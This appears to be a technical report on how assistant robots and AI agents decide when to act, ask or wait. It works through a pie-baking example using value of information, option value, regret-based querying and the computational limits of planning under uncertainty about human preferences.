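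Woodward and Wood include the teacher's state of mind in the hidden state, along with the task, because a key press alone doesn't show what she is approving. At any moment she might be waiting, approving the ball to move, approving the ball to measure from, approving the distance, or pressing the key by mistake, which has a 0.5% chance in every half-second step. They also allow for slow reactions by making the chance of an approving press climb for two seconds after the robot lights the right ball and fade over two seconds after the light goes out. They set all these figures by intuition.

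In one trial the teacher pressed the key by mistake after three seconds, while the wrong ball was lit. The robot picked up that ball a second later and began trying out distances. As time passed without another press, a mistake looked more and more likely, and at 36 seconds the robot put the ball down and tried another.

Twenty-two students each taught two robots without knowing which was which. The POMDP controlled one, and one of four other students secretly controlled the other. The POMDP robot planned 2.5 seconds ahead and announced the task once its estimated probability exceeded 98%. Both robots got every task right, but the POMDP robot took longer. The teachers rated its intelligence at 8.26 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.30 for the human-controlled robot. Woodward and Wood describe the gap as not significant, though only one of the 22 teachers rated the POMDP robot higher.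 This is a good result for a machine that receives one kind of signal, but a test with 24 possible tasks provides little evidence about how the method would work in kitchens.

The robot's objective differs from those of the other models. At every step Woodward and Wood charge it for the *entropy* of its belief:

C(b) = − Σ b(θ) log b(θ)

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the robot is sure and largest when every possibility is equally likely. In the Bellman equation above, uncertainty about θ does harm only when it leads to a worse action. An entropy penalty applies to all uncertainty, whether or not it affects what the robot will do. If Alice is equally likely to want any of three fillings, the entropy is about 1.6 bits. If she is equally likely to paint her house any of eight colours, it is 3 bits. A robot that chooses questions to reduce entropy as much as possible would therefore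 ask about the paint first, even when only the filling affects what it does next.

This makes sense for Woodward and Wood's purpose, because they separate communicating a task from carrying it out. While the robot is only learning, it doesn't have to choose between working on the pie and asking a question. In this report's terms, it is a two-phase agent that plans ahead within its learning phase. Woodward and Wood recognised the limits of this approach and suggested that a robot that moves smoothly between learning and doing might instead minimise the cost to the human, measured by her own hidden cost function. That change would give their model the same kind of objective as an assistance game.

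### What the model takes as given

The equations assume that θ stays the same throughout an episode, but this can fail even in simple games. Fern and colleagues assigned goals to the people in their experiments because, in earlier informal tests, people who chose their own goals had changed them partway through. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a different θ in every round but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before the game begins, so the assistant's actions cannot change what the person will want.

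The robot must also start with a list of possible preferences that includes the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies each θ's prior probability, so a θ that starts at zero stays at zero whatever Alice says. If she wants rhubarb and the list has only apple, blueberry and cherry, the robot will become confident of something false. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the fixed list. Its agent keeps a set of goals written as ordinary sentences, each with a probability, and revises the set during the conversation.

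Finally, the robot needs the right response model, because it uses that model to interpret everything the person says and does when it updates its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal their simulated robot expected the human to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching. One that expected perfect behaviour also did badly, because it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path. The robot did best when it expected the human to be good at the task but make some mistakes.

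## When is it best to act, ask or wait?

The pie problem is small enough to solve by hand. The numbers in this version are made up for illustration. Alice wants apple with probability 0.5, blueberry with probability 0.3 and cherry with probability 0.2. The robot earns 10 points for making the pie she wants and nothing for any other pie. It loses 1 point for each hour until the pie is ready and 0.5 points for each question. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking take another. The robot can start at hour 0, but it can't reach Alice until hour 2, when she answers at once and correctly. It has time and fruit for only one pie.

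| Plan | Pie ready | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess apple and bake straight away | hour 2 | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | hour 4 | 10 − 4 − 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill it | hour 3 | 10 − 3 − 0.5 = 6.5 |

Both plans that include a question score higher than guessing, which is wrong half the time. Making the crust first adds another point because Alice gets her pie an hour sooner.

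### Working backwards

Comparing whole plans is easy when there are three of them, but longer problems have too many to compare. *Backward induction* finds the best choice at the last decision, then uses the value of that choice to evaluate the options at the decision before it, working back to the first decision. This amounts to solving the Bellman equation from the end.

Suppose the robot has an empty crust at hour 2. If it asks, it loses 0.5 points for the question and 1 for the extra hour, then serves a pie worth 10, so it can expect 8.5 points from then on. If it guesses apple, it can expect 5 − 1 = 4. It should ask, so an empty crust at hour 2 is worth 8.5 points.

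One hour earlier, the robot has just finished the crust. Filling it with apples is still worth 4. Waiting loses 1 point and leads to the position worth 8.5, so waiting is worth 7.5. At hour 0, making the crust takes an hour, which also loses 1 point, and leads to the position worth 7.5, so the whole plan is worth 6.5. The robot could start the crust as late as hour 1 and still have it ready for Alice's answer.

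The replanning agent also makes the crust at hour 0. At hour 1, it doesn't count on an answer, so it expects that waiting would only lose an hour before it made the same guess. It values waiting at 3 and filling the crust now at 4, so it puts in the apples. The pie comes out of the oven at hour 2, just when Alice could have said what she wanted. The agent's total is 3, the same as for an agent that never planned to ask. It acts too soon here, though it started too late in the case where a wrong pie did harm.

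### When guessing is better

Let p be the probability of the likeliest filling and c the cost of a question. Guessing is worth 10p − 2, and making the crust and then asking is worth 7 − c. Guessing wins if

10(1 − p) > 1 + c is false, that is, if 10(1 − p) < 1 + c.

The left side is the number of points the robot expects to lose by guessing wrong, and the right side is the number it loses by finding out, which takes one hour and one question. If the probability of apple is 0.5, guessing is better only if each question deducts more than 4 points. If each question deducts 0.5 points, guessing is better only if one filling has a probability above 0.85.

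Software has long used thresholds like these. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Below one threshold it did nothing, above a higher one it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, and in between it asked. Each threshold is the probability at which two options have the same expected value, so it changes with the stakes. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting should be higher then. The threshold falls when the user is in a rush, because failing to help does more harm.

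*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same reasoning to robots that take instructions through a language model. It assigns a penalty of 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear, the average penalty is 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so the robot should act when p is above 5/6. Doubling the penalty for asking about a clear instruction lowers this threshold to 5/7. If the alternative is that the instruction is unsafe, with a penalty of 20 for carrying it out and 2 for asking about it, the threshold rises to 18/19. On household instructions, this method had an average penalty of 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods, one of which gave the model the penalties and let it choose. The advantage was less consistent in new settings, and each decision took eleven calls to the model instead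 of one.

People also ask more when mistakes have worse consequences, though they don't seem to follow a precise threshold. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had about 120 people rate how likely they would be to act or ask in various situations. In one, a friend wants a pot from one of several closed cabinets, and a mistake means opening the wrong cabinet. In another, a mistake means breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when the instruction became uncertain, but only by about 4.5 when mistakes became more serious. Adding a third possibility to the original two didn't change the ratings. Participants faced no penalty for asking, which may be why "if unsure, ask" describes them fairly well.

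### Work to do while waiting

A robot that ignored the option of making the crust first would set its threshold for guessing too low. It would compare guessing with asking before it starts, which is worth 5.5, and would stop asking once the probability of apple reached 0.75. At a probability of 0.8, guessing is worth 6, which is more than 5.5 but less than the 6.5 the robot gets by making the crust and then asking. Whether the question is worth asking depends on what else the robot can do before the answer comes.

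Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove a related result for software agents that can search old records for a missing answer as well as ask a person. In each period the agent can either search or work, and the person is only sometimes available. In one example, the records have a 50% chance of holding the answer and the person has a 50% chance of being free in any period. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An otherwise identical agent with one unit of unrelated work should ask at once, then do the work while the person replies, or search if the person isn't free. The person then has to answer 75% of the time, and asking early only lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55.

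There is also a limit to how long the robot should wait. If Alice becomes reachable at hour h, making the crust and then asking has a value of 8.5 − h, which beats guessing if she is free before hour 5.5. The robot may not know when she will be free. Suppose it has an empty crust and the same chance of reaching her in each coming hour. Reaching her raises the value of its position by 4.5, from 4 to 8.5, and each hour of waiting reduces the value by 1. The robot should therefore wait if the chance is above 1 ÷ 4.5, or about 22%, and otherwise put in the apples.

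### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose that Alice is on the bad phone line again, so the robot hears the right filling 80% of the time and each wrong one 10%. If the robot asks once and bakes whatever it hears, its plan is worth 8 − 3 − 0.5 = 4.5. That is 2 points less than with perfect answers but still better than guessing. Each further percentage point of error lowers the plan's value by 0.1. The extra hour and the question together take away 1.5 points, or 15% of the value of a right pie. A guess is right 50% of the time, so asking is better than guessing only if the robot hears the right filling more than 65% of the time.

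*CAPTURE* (2026), which studies LLM agents that adapt to individual users, treats such questions more generally. It proves that an agent allowed to ask, with a fixed penalty for asking and some risk of a wrong answer, can outperform every rule for deciding without asking. It also notes that an agent can do better still by combining the answer with what it already knew.

Combining the two shows when the robot should ask again. If it hears "cherry", the probability of cherry is only 67%, because cherry was unlikely to begin with. A second question, with independent errors, would raise the chance of serving the right pie to 80%. This adds 1.33 points to the expected reward, more than the 0.5 points lost by asking. If the robot hears "apple", the probability of apple is already 89%, and apple would remain the best choice even if the next answer were "cherry", so a second question would be a waste.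 Because follow-up questions are sometimes worth asking, a robot that can use them should still ask a first question at accuracies slightly below 65%.

An agent needs to check more when mistakes are severe. In the "tiger" problem, a standard exercise in MIT (2025) lecture slides, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the right door 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If it listens again and gets the same result, it is 97% sure, and opening the door is worth about 6.7. The agent therefore has to listen at least twice, though 85% accuracy would be enough for something low-stakes, such as choosing a pie.

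### Keeping options open

So far one crust has suited every filling. Suppose instead that making a common crust, which suits any filling, subtracts 0.5 from the plan's value, while making a crust that suits only apple subtracts nothing. If the robot makes the common crust, it gets 6.5 − 0.5 = 6.0. If it makes the apple crust and Alice wants apple, it gets 6.5. If she wants something else, it throws the crust away, makes the common one and serves the pie an hour later, for 10 − 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5. The two cases are equally likely, so starting with the apple crust is worth 5.75.

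The common crust is better by 0.25, even though half the time the robot will turn out not to have needed it. It costs more, but it lets the robot use any answer Alice gives. It is the best choice while apple's probability is below two thirds. Between two thirds and about 0.82, the robot should make the apple crust, ask, and start again if necessary. Above 0.82, it should bake an apple pie without asking. A replanning agent would never choose the common crust.

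Economists met the same problem in decisions about land. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but it can't easily restore the valley after building one. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped introduce what economists now call *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, a step can't be undone and waiting could bring more information. If the robot could bake a second pie, for instance, it could serve apple at hour 2, ask whether that was right, and have another pie ready by hour 4 if it wasn't. That plan is also worth 6.5 on average, so filling the crust early would do no harm.

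Option value has two common meanings, which give different numbers for the pie. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth once the decision-maker has chosen to keep the option open. Leaving the crust empty until hour 2 is worth 6.5 in total if the robot can ask and 2 if it can't, so the quasi-option value is 4.5. The other measure, from investment theory, is the net gain from keeping the option open instead of committing now. Committing now is worth 3, so the net gain is 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. This is 1 point lower than the quasi-option value because it also counts the point lost by waiting an hour.

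When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the right week, which was useful whatever the day, and left the user to pick the day. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly as a general principle, because users then have less to undo.

Tiomkin, Kıcıman and colleagues (2020) go further and make the person's ability to control their surroundings the assistant's only objective, so it doesn't need to infer a goal. This is attractive when nobody can list the possible goals. In the pie example, however, whether the common crust is worthwhile depends on how likely Alice is to want each pie, so an assistant that ignores those probabilities can't tell when it is.

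Options also disappear gradually during a long task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reason that an answer is worth at most its original value multiplied by the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on it. To test the effect of timing, they gave LLM agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at fixed points. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In one set of tasks with software tools, agents solved 78% of tasks when they learned the missing goal 10% of the way through, 50% when they learned it at 30%, and 39% when they learned it at 70%, which was about the same as for agents that never learned it.

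Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but agents that received it 90% of the way through a task solved only 25% of tasks, compared with 33% for agents that never received it. Some of the groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. An ideal planner could ignore an answer that came too late and be no worse off, but these agents may have spoiled usable work by trying to change it at the last moment.

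### A question that changes nothing

Suppose the robot has the empty crust in front of it at hour 2 and first asks Alice which of eight colours she would paint her house. If her taste in paint has nothing to do with her taste in pies, the probabilities of apple, blueberry and cherry stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever she says. After each of the eight answers, the robot's best next step is still to ask about the filling, and its position is still worth 8.5. The average over the answers is therefore 8.5, the same as before the question.

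The paint question is worth nothing to the robot, even if its answer removes more uncertainty than the answer about the filling. Asking it subtracts 0.5 points, so the robot's total falls from 6.5 to 6.0. The filling question is worth 5 points before the deduction for asking, because the answer raises the chance of serving the right pie from one half to certainty. The paint question would be worth something only if the robot had a decision that depended on the answer, such as which tins to order.

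## How can a robot tell which question is worth asking?

Alice's taste in paint was an easy case because no answer could have changed the pie. More often, a robot has several questions that would each help a little, and it needs a score to compare them. Most methods use one of two scores. *Value of information* is how much an answer is expected to improve later decisions, before subtracting any penalty for asking. *Information gain* is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, whether or not it changes any decision.

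### Two scores that disagree

Suppose Alice has asked for cherry pie and the robot still has to choose a dish and a topping. Her grandmother's old dish browns the crust better than the ordinary one. Using it adds 2 points if Alice doesn't mind and subtracts 30 if she does, and the robot estimates a 5% chance that she minds. She is equally likely to want cream or ice cream on top. The right topping adds 1 point and the wrong one adds nothing.

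Let U(π, b) be the average reward of policy π under belief b, and let bₒ be the robot's belief after it hears answer o. The value of information of question q is

VOI(q) = Σ P(o | q, b) · [max over π of U(π, bₒ)] − max over π of U(π, b)

The sum runs over the possible answers. In the first term, the robot picks the best policy after hearing the answer, while in the second it must pick one now, without the answer.

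Using the old dish without asking is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.4 points, so a robot that doesn't ask will use it. If the robot asks first, it uses the old dish only with permission, which is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points. The question is therefore worth 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5 points. Asking about the topping raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so that question is worth 0.5 points.

Information gain uses the entropy H, the measure of uncertainty that Woodward and Wood charged their robot for:

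IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(o | q, b) · H(bₒ)

The topping question removes one bit of uncertainty, the most any yes-or-no question can. The dish question removes only 0.29 bits, because the robot was already fairly sure of the answer. If the robot can ask one question and picks it by information gain, it asks about the topping and ends up 1 point worse off on average than if it had asked about the dish.

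Information gain remains popular partly because it takes little computation. The robot only has to update its belief for each possible answer, whereas value of information also requires a new plan for each one.

### Why a free answer can't hurt

The value of information can't be negative, because a robot can always ignore an answer and keep its old policy. That policy is worth as much on average as before, since the updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, average out to the belief the robot started with. The robot switches only if another policy looks better under its new belief.

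A single answer can still be bad news. If Alice says that she does mind about the dish, the robot's expected reward falls from 0.4 to 0, and the question seems to have done harm. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, avoid this confusion by judging the old and new policies under the same updated belief:

Gain(q, o) = U(πₒ, bₒ) − U(π, bₒ)

Here π is the policy the robot would have followed without asking, and πₒ is the best policy after answer o. If Alice says she minds, going ahead with the old dish would have been worth −30, so asking gains the robot 30 points. If she doesn't mind, the robot carries on as planned and gains nothing. The average gain is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, the same as before.

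The argument holds even if some answers are mistaken, as long as the robot knows how often this happens. But it assumes that asking has no penalty, that the robot has the same options afterwards and that the robot interprets the answer correctly. If each interruption subtracts 0.5 points, asking about the topping is no better than guessing, and at 0.6 the robot should guess. If the robot holds back the pie for two hours until Alice replies about the dish, at a loss of 1 point per hour, it loses 2 points to gain 1.5. It may also lose the use of the oven.

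If a robot has a wrong model of how Alice answers questions, asking her can do harm, even when it takes no time and doesn't bother her. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she minds the robot using the dish. Using it is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2, so a robot that doesn't ask leaves it in the cupboard and gets 0. Now suppose the robot asks while Alice is on the phone, when she says "fine" to any question without listening. If the robot takes this as permission, it uses the dish and gets −1.2 on average. If it knows how she behaves on the phone, it doesn't change its belief and still gets 0.

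### Choosing questions by the worst case

Both scores need probabilities, which a designer may not have for a new user. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. *Regret* is how much a policy loses compared with the best policy for the person's true preferences. Their robot picks the policy whose worst possible regret is smallest:

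min over π of { max over θ of [ U*(θ) − U(π, θ) ] }

where U*(θ) is the value of the best policy for θ. The ordinary dish can lose at most 2 points, if Alice turns out not to mind. The old one can lose 30, so this robot leaves it in the cupboard even if the chance that she minds is one in a million. That is the main drawback of planning for the worst case, but in return the robot gets a guaranteed limit on its loss. It would also ask about the dish first, since that removes a possible loss of 2 points and the topping question removes a possible loss of 1.

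Regan and Boutilier's questions have the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds on that reward. Their best method looks for rewards that are both very uncertain and important to either the robot's own policy or the policy that could outperform it by the most. In 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a policy that was certain to be optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total width of the reward bounds was still 67.8% of its starting value, so the robot could be certain what to do without learning most of the person's preferences. A method that always asked about the most uncertain reward reduced the total width to 15.6% but took longer to find good policies.

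*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses worst-case regret to choose which permissions a robot should ask for. In one example, a robot has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The person hasn't said which of these changes are acceptable, so the robot treats each as forbidden until she allows it.

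The robot first works out which permissions could matter. It finds the best route when everything is allowed, then forbids the changes that route makes and finds the next best, and so on. One of the boxes and one of the doors never appear on a best route, whatever else the person allows, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. It then asks about a limited number of the other permissions together, choosing the set with the smallest worst-case regret.

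The choice of question depends on how easily the robot can work around a refusal. In a variant where the robot may ask about two things, a robot using a simpler method asks whether it may open a door and whether it may leave the door open. With Zhang and colleagues' method, the robot asks about opening the door and about the carpet. It skips the question about leaving the door open because closing the door takes only one extra step.

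*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) discusses a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because the designer's model didn't include the rug. Like the robot whose list of pies left out rhubarb, this one can't ask about something missing from its model.

### Asking only about what could change the plan

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016), Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied an agent that sees how good its last action was only if it accepts a penalty for asking. It should ask when the expected value of the observation is higher than the penalty. Asking about a situation is never worthwhile if every policy passes through it. In chess, for example, an agent gains nothing by learning how much someone likes the opening position, since every game starts there. The researchers tested this in a small world shaped like a long Y, where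 only the two tips are worth asking about. Methods that estimated the value of each observation did better there than methods that asked about every place equally often. In a world shaped like a single chain, the value-estimating methods asked too much and did worse.

Information gain can take the plan into account too, if the robot measures its uncertainty about which plan is best. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food but has time for only a few items. Two routes could be best, depending on the person's tastes. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so only the apple and the corn affect the choice, and the robot needs to ask two questions instead of four.

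One method draws several possible reward functions from the robot's belief and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, and the robot asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues tested this method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated clips of their movement in place of a person. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot trained this way had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 when it chose questions at random and 13.3 when it maximised information gain about the whole reward function. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Maximising information gain did worse than choosing at random for both robots because it spread questions over parts of the corridor that the robot had no reason to visit.

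The improvement took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the other methods. In a larger version with 1,400 comparisons between clips, the method learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few tasks. It helps a two-phase agent ask better questions, but it assumes that the robot can practise without limit, and it never weighs a question against a physical action.

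*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) compared the two kinds of score. The agent asked a simulated operator "what would you do here?" about places on a grid, which might contain goals to reach and puddles to avoid. One method chose questions by value of information, the other by how unsure the agent was about the operator's choice. The value method was always better for the first question. When rewards far in the future counted for little, the uncertainty method was no better than random, because it asked about places that the agent wouldn't reach for a long time. But in one of the four settings, the uncertainty method was ahead by the fourth question.

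It also scored each question about 200 times faster, which matters when there are many questions. In a driving task with limited computing time, the best approach was to shortlist questions by uncertainty, then choose among them by value of information.

Some planners add a bonus for information gain to the expected reward. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, did this for a robot that tidies up with a partner and learns by watching which objects the partner prefers to handle. The robot favours actions that give the partner a chance to reveal a preference. The bonus switches off once the most likely explanations of the partner's behaviour all predict the same next move. With simulated partners, the bonus lowered the team's reward in the first round or two and made little difference later. How well the robot's model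 fitted the partner mattered more. When a partner was deliberately trying to teach, a robot whose model included teaching did better than Zhao and colleagues' robot, whose model left it out.

### Asking in the middle of a task

Lindner and colleagues' method, *information directed reward learning*, uses questions during training. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had a robot ask questions while it was working. Each question asks the person to choose between two actions, such as slowing down behind another car or changing lanes to overtake it. The robot trains in advance on many possible preferences, so it already has an estimate of how good each action would be for each kind of person. At every step it calculates the value of information for a range of action pairs, and asks about the pair with the highest value if that value is above a set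 threshold.

In this calculation, the robot has to average over the possible preferences first and then pick the best action. The paper's formula reverses these steps, which assumes the robot can already choose the right action for each kind of person, so every question would be worth zero. The paper's text describes the workable version, in which an answer is valuable because it improves the one action the robot is about to take.

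The method looks only one question ahead. It values each action too optimistically, as if the robot would do exactly what the person wants from the next step on. It is also too pessimistic in assuming that the robot will never ask another question. Myers and colleagues suggest that these errors may partly cancel out, since the robot will often be able to ask when its uncertainty starts to matter.

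In an online study, 22 people each supervised a simulated car under three methods for deciding when to ask a question, without knowing which was which. The car asked 8.2 questions on average with the value method. It asked 10.3 with a method based on asking when uncertain, and 8.5 of those repeated the question from the step before. Among people who cared more about speed than about lanes, the car's average speed differed from the preferred speed by 7.9% with the value method, 14.7% with the uncertainty method and 11.3% with questions at random times. People rated the value method 5.3 out of 7 for asking at important moments, and the uncertainty method 4.0. Their other ratings also favoured the value method over the uncertainty method, but not by a statistically significant margin.

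The researchers had told the participants to be consistent in their preferences. The method also assumes that people answer immediately, which is hard for someone in a moving car. Myers and colleagues propose predicting several steps ahead which questions will be valuable, to give people more time. The designer tunes the threshold until the robot asks about as often as desired, so it doesn't necessarily reflect how much an interruption burdens the person.

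Later work has extended value of information to open-ended requests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' 2026 system uses it to choose between questions that a language model writes.

### What a one-question method misses

Most of these methods for choosing questions are *myopic*, meaning that they score each question as if it were the last thing the robot would learn. Cohn and colleagues proved in 2010 that their version, *expected myopic gain*, picks the best question if the agent can ask exactly one, must ask it now and then sticks to its policy, conditions that real tasks rarely meet.

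Two questions can be valuable together even if neither is useful alone. Suppose a short cut would save a robot 4 points, but the robot needs permission both to open a door and to move a box. It estimates a 50% chance of getting each permission, and each question loses it 0.5 points. A myopic robot evaluates each question separately and sees no benefit in either, because one permission is useless without the other, so it takes the long way round. A robot that looks ahead asks about the door and, if the answer is yes, about the box. It gets to use the short cut a quarter of the time, which gains it 1 point on average. It asks an average of 1.5 questions, which lose it 0.75 points, so its average net gain is 0.25 points.

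Krueger and colleagues describe a similar problem for an agent that chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards and incurs a penalty for each observation. One more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so a myopic agent gives it little or no value and stops observing too soon. They instead estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's choice, and compare the total penalty for those observations with what the agent might lose by committing now.

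The order of the questions also matters. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considered a robot that starts without a route it knows is permitted and asks until it finds one or can prove that none exists. In one of their examples, the robot has two possible routes. Both need the same permission, which has a 50% chance of being granted, and each also needs one of its own, which has a 60% chance. Asking about the shared permission first takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time a single "no" rules out both routes. An obvious alternative is to pick the most likely route and start with whichever of its permissions is most likely to be granted, which takes 2.24 questions on average.

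Zhang and colleagues score each question by its expected progress towards both finding a route and ruling out every route. In tests with 14 carpets, this scoring method needed close to the fewest possible questions. Computing the best question exactly took about 41 seconds each time, while the approximate methods were much faster.

A physical action can also make a later question unnecessary. Suppose Alice's freezer has a 50% chance of containing ice cream, the fridge certainly contains cream, and asking a quick question takes 0.1 points off the robot's score. The robot has to open the freezer anyway to get the cherries. If it asks about the topping first, it can serve the one she wants 75% of the time, compared with 50% if it doesn't ask. The question is therefore worth 0.25, so a myopic robot asks it at once and scores 0.65 on average. A robot that opens the freezer first and asks only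 if it finds ice cream averages 0.7, because it serves the right topping just as often but asks only half the time.

Cohn and colleagues measured how much a myopic method overvalues a question when the agent is going to learn something else anyway. In one small problem, the method valued its question at 0.0212. The question added only 0.0164 once the agent had also received one random piece of information, and 0.0121 once it had received two. An agent that relied on the first figure would sometimes ask a question that wasn't worth asking.

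They also tried a simple correction in which the robot, if its next step would be the same whatever the answer, takes that step and then decides again whether to ask. In a nine-square grid where an agent could ask one question about where its moves would lead, this raised the average benefit of the question from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent waited until it knew which hazard it was near. The correction made no difference for questions about rewards, because those answers were useful from the start.

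Looking ahead doesn't always help much. When the agent in the grid could ask two questions about rewards, choosing them myopically, one at a time, gained 2.31 on average, while the best pair fixed in advance gained 2.13. The myopic agent had the advantage of choosing its second question after hearing the first answer.

At Alice's house, the correction makes the robot open the freezer before it asks about the topping, since it needs the cherries either way. But if Alice is about to leave for the day, the same correction makes the robot put off its question until she has gone. To avoid that, it has to plan several steps ahead, which takes far more computation.

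## How are longer plans computed?

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. Suppose a robot in Alice's kitchen has five possible actions, including queries, and makes one of three observations after each. A three-step plan specifies one first action, three second actions (one for each observation) and nine third actions. That makes 13 choices with five options each, or about 1.2 billion possible plans. A four-step plan involves 40 choices, which gives about 9 × 10²⁷ possible plans.

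Each yes-or-no preference also doubles the number of possible values of θ. If Alice has ten such preferences, θ has 1,024 possible values, and the robot's belief is a list of 1,024 probabilities. A complete policy specifies what to do under every possible belief. Even if every probability is rounded to a multiple of 10%, there are 66 possible beliefs about three fillings and more than 20 million about twenty.

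### How hard the problem is

An algorithm doesn't have to list every plan, but even a clever one probably can't always find the best plan quickly. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies hidden-goal decision processes, in which an assistant can see everything except the person's goal. It proves that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Researchers generally believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem quickly.

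The result holds even if every action has a predictable effect, because the person's choices can be random. Ordinary POMDPs with predictable effects belong to a class that researchers believe is easier.

The proof turns a known hard puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting switches, and the person sets hers by tossing a coin. Her hidden goal is one condition from a list, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off", and the assistant earns a reward only if that condition holds at the end. The assistant doesn't find out in time which condition it is. To be certain of the reward, it needs a strategy that satisfies every condition on the list however the coin lands, and deciding whether such a strategy exists is PSPACE-complete.

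Fern and colleagues call such cases "pathological" because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. The actions of someone making a pie reveal much more about the goal.

### When a simple rule is nearly as good

Fern and Tadepalli therefore looked for conditions under which an assistant can do well without planning ahead. They assume that the person is competent on her own, that she accepts help whenever it suits her goal, and that unsuitable help does no harm. For example, an assistant that opens doors saves her some effort when it opens the one she was about to use, and she ignores any others it opens.

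The assistant uses a myopic rule. It keeps a list of the goals consistent with what the person has done so far, each with its original probability. At every step, it offers the help that suits the goals with the largest total probability.

Each time the person turns down an offer, the total probability of the goals left on the list falls by at least half. If the offer suited more than half of that total, all the goals it suited drop out. If it suited less than half, the only goals left are those suited by what she did instead, and their total probability can't be higher than the offer's because the assistant had picked the offer with the highest total. A goal that started with a probability of one eighth can therefore lead to at most three rejected offers. On average, the number of rejected offers is no higher than the entropy of the starting belief, measured in bits. This limit is about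 1.5 for a person with three goals whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and about 10 for a person with 1,000 equally likely goals.

Even with unlimited computing power, an assistant can't always do much better than the myopic rule. Fern and Tadepalli describe a task with 1,024 goals, for example, in which any assistant makes at least five wrong offers on average, while the myopic rule makes at most ten. If each goal leaves the person only one acceptable action at every point, the myopic rule is optimal.

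Baking a pie for Alice doesn't meet the third condition, because a robot that fills the crust with the wrong fruit does harm. The theorem also covers only assistants that watch, and Fern and colleagues tested none that could ask. They expected that an assistant that asks questions would need to look only a little way ahead. That is probably true when the answer affects the next step, but a robot that makes a crust at noon because it will ask about the filling at six has to look six hours ahead.

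### Assuming the answer will come anyway

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, needed a robot arm to react many times a second while someone steered it with a joystick. They used a shortcut called *hindsight optimisation*, or QMDP. For each possible θ, the robot works out how good an action would be if it knew θ from the next step on. It then averages these values over its belief:

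Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ)

This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after one step. A replanning agent makes the opposite mistake by assuming that it will never learn anything more. Neither has a reason to ask a question. In the timed pie problem, a robot with an empty crust and Alice in the kitchen should ask about the filling, because asking is worth 8.5 points. But a robot that uses this shortcut values a short pause at 9 because it expects to know the filling afterward, so it keeps pausing and never asks.

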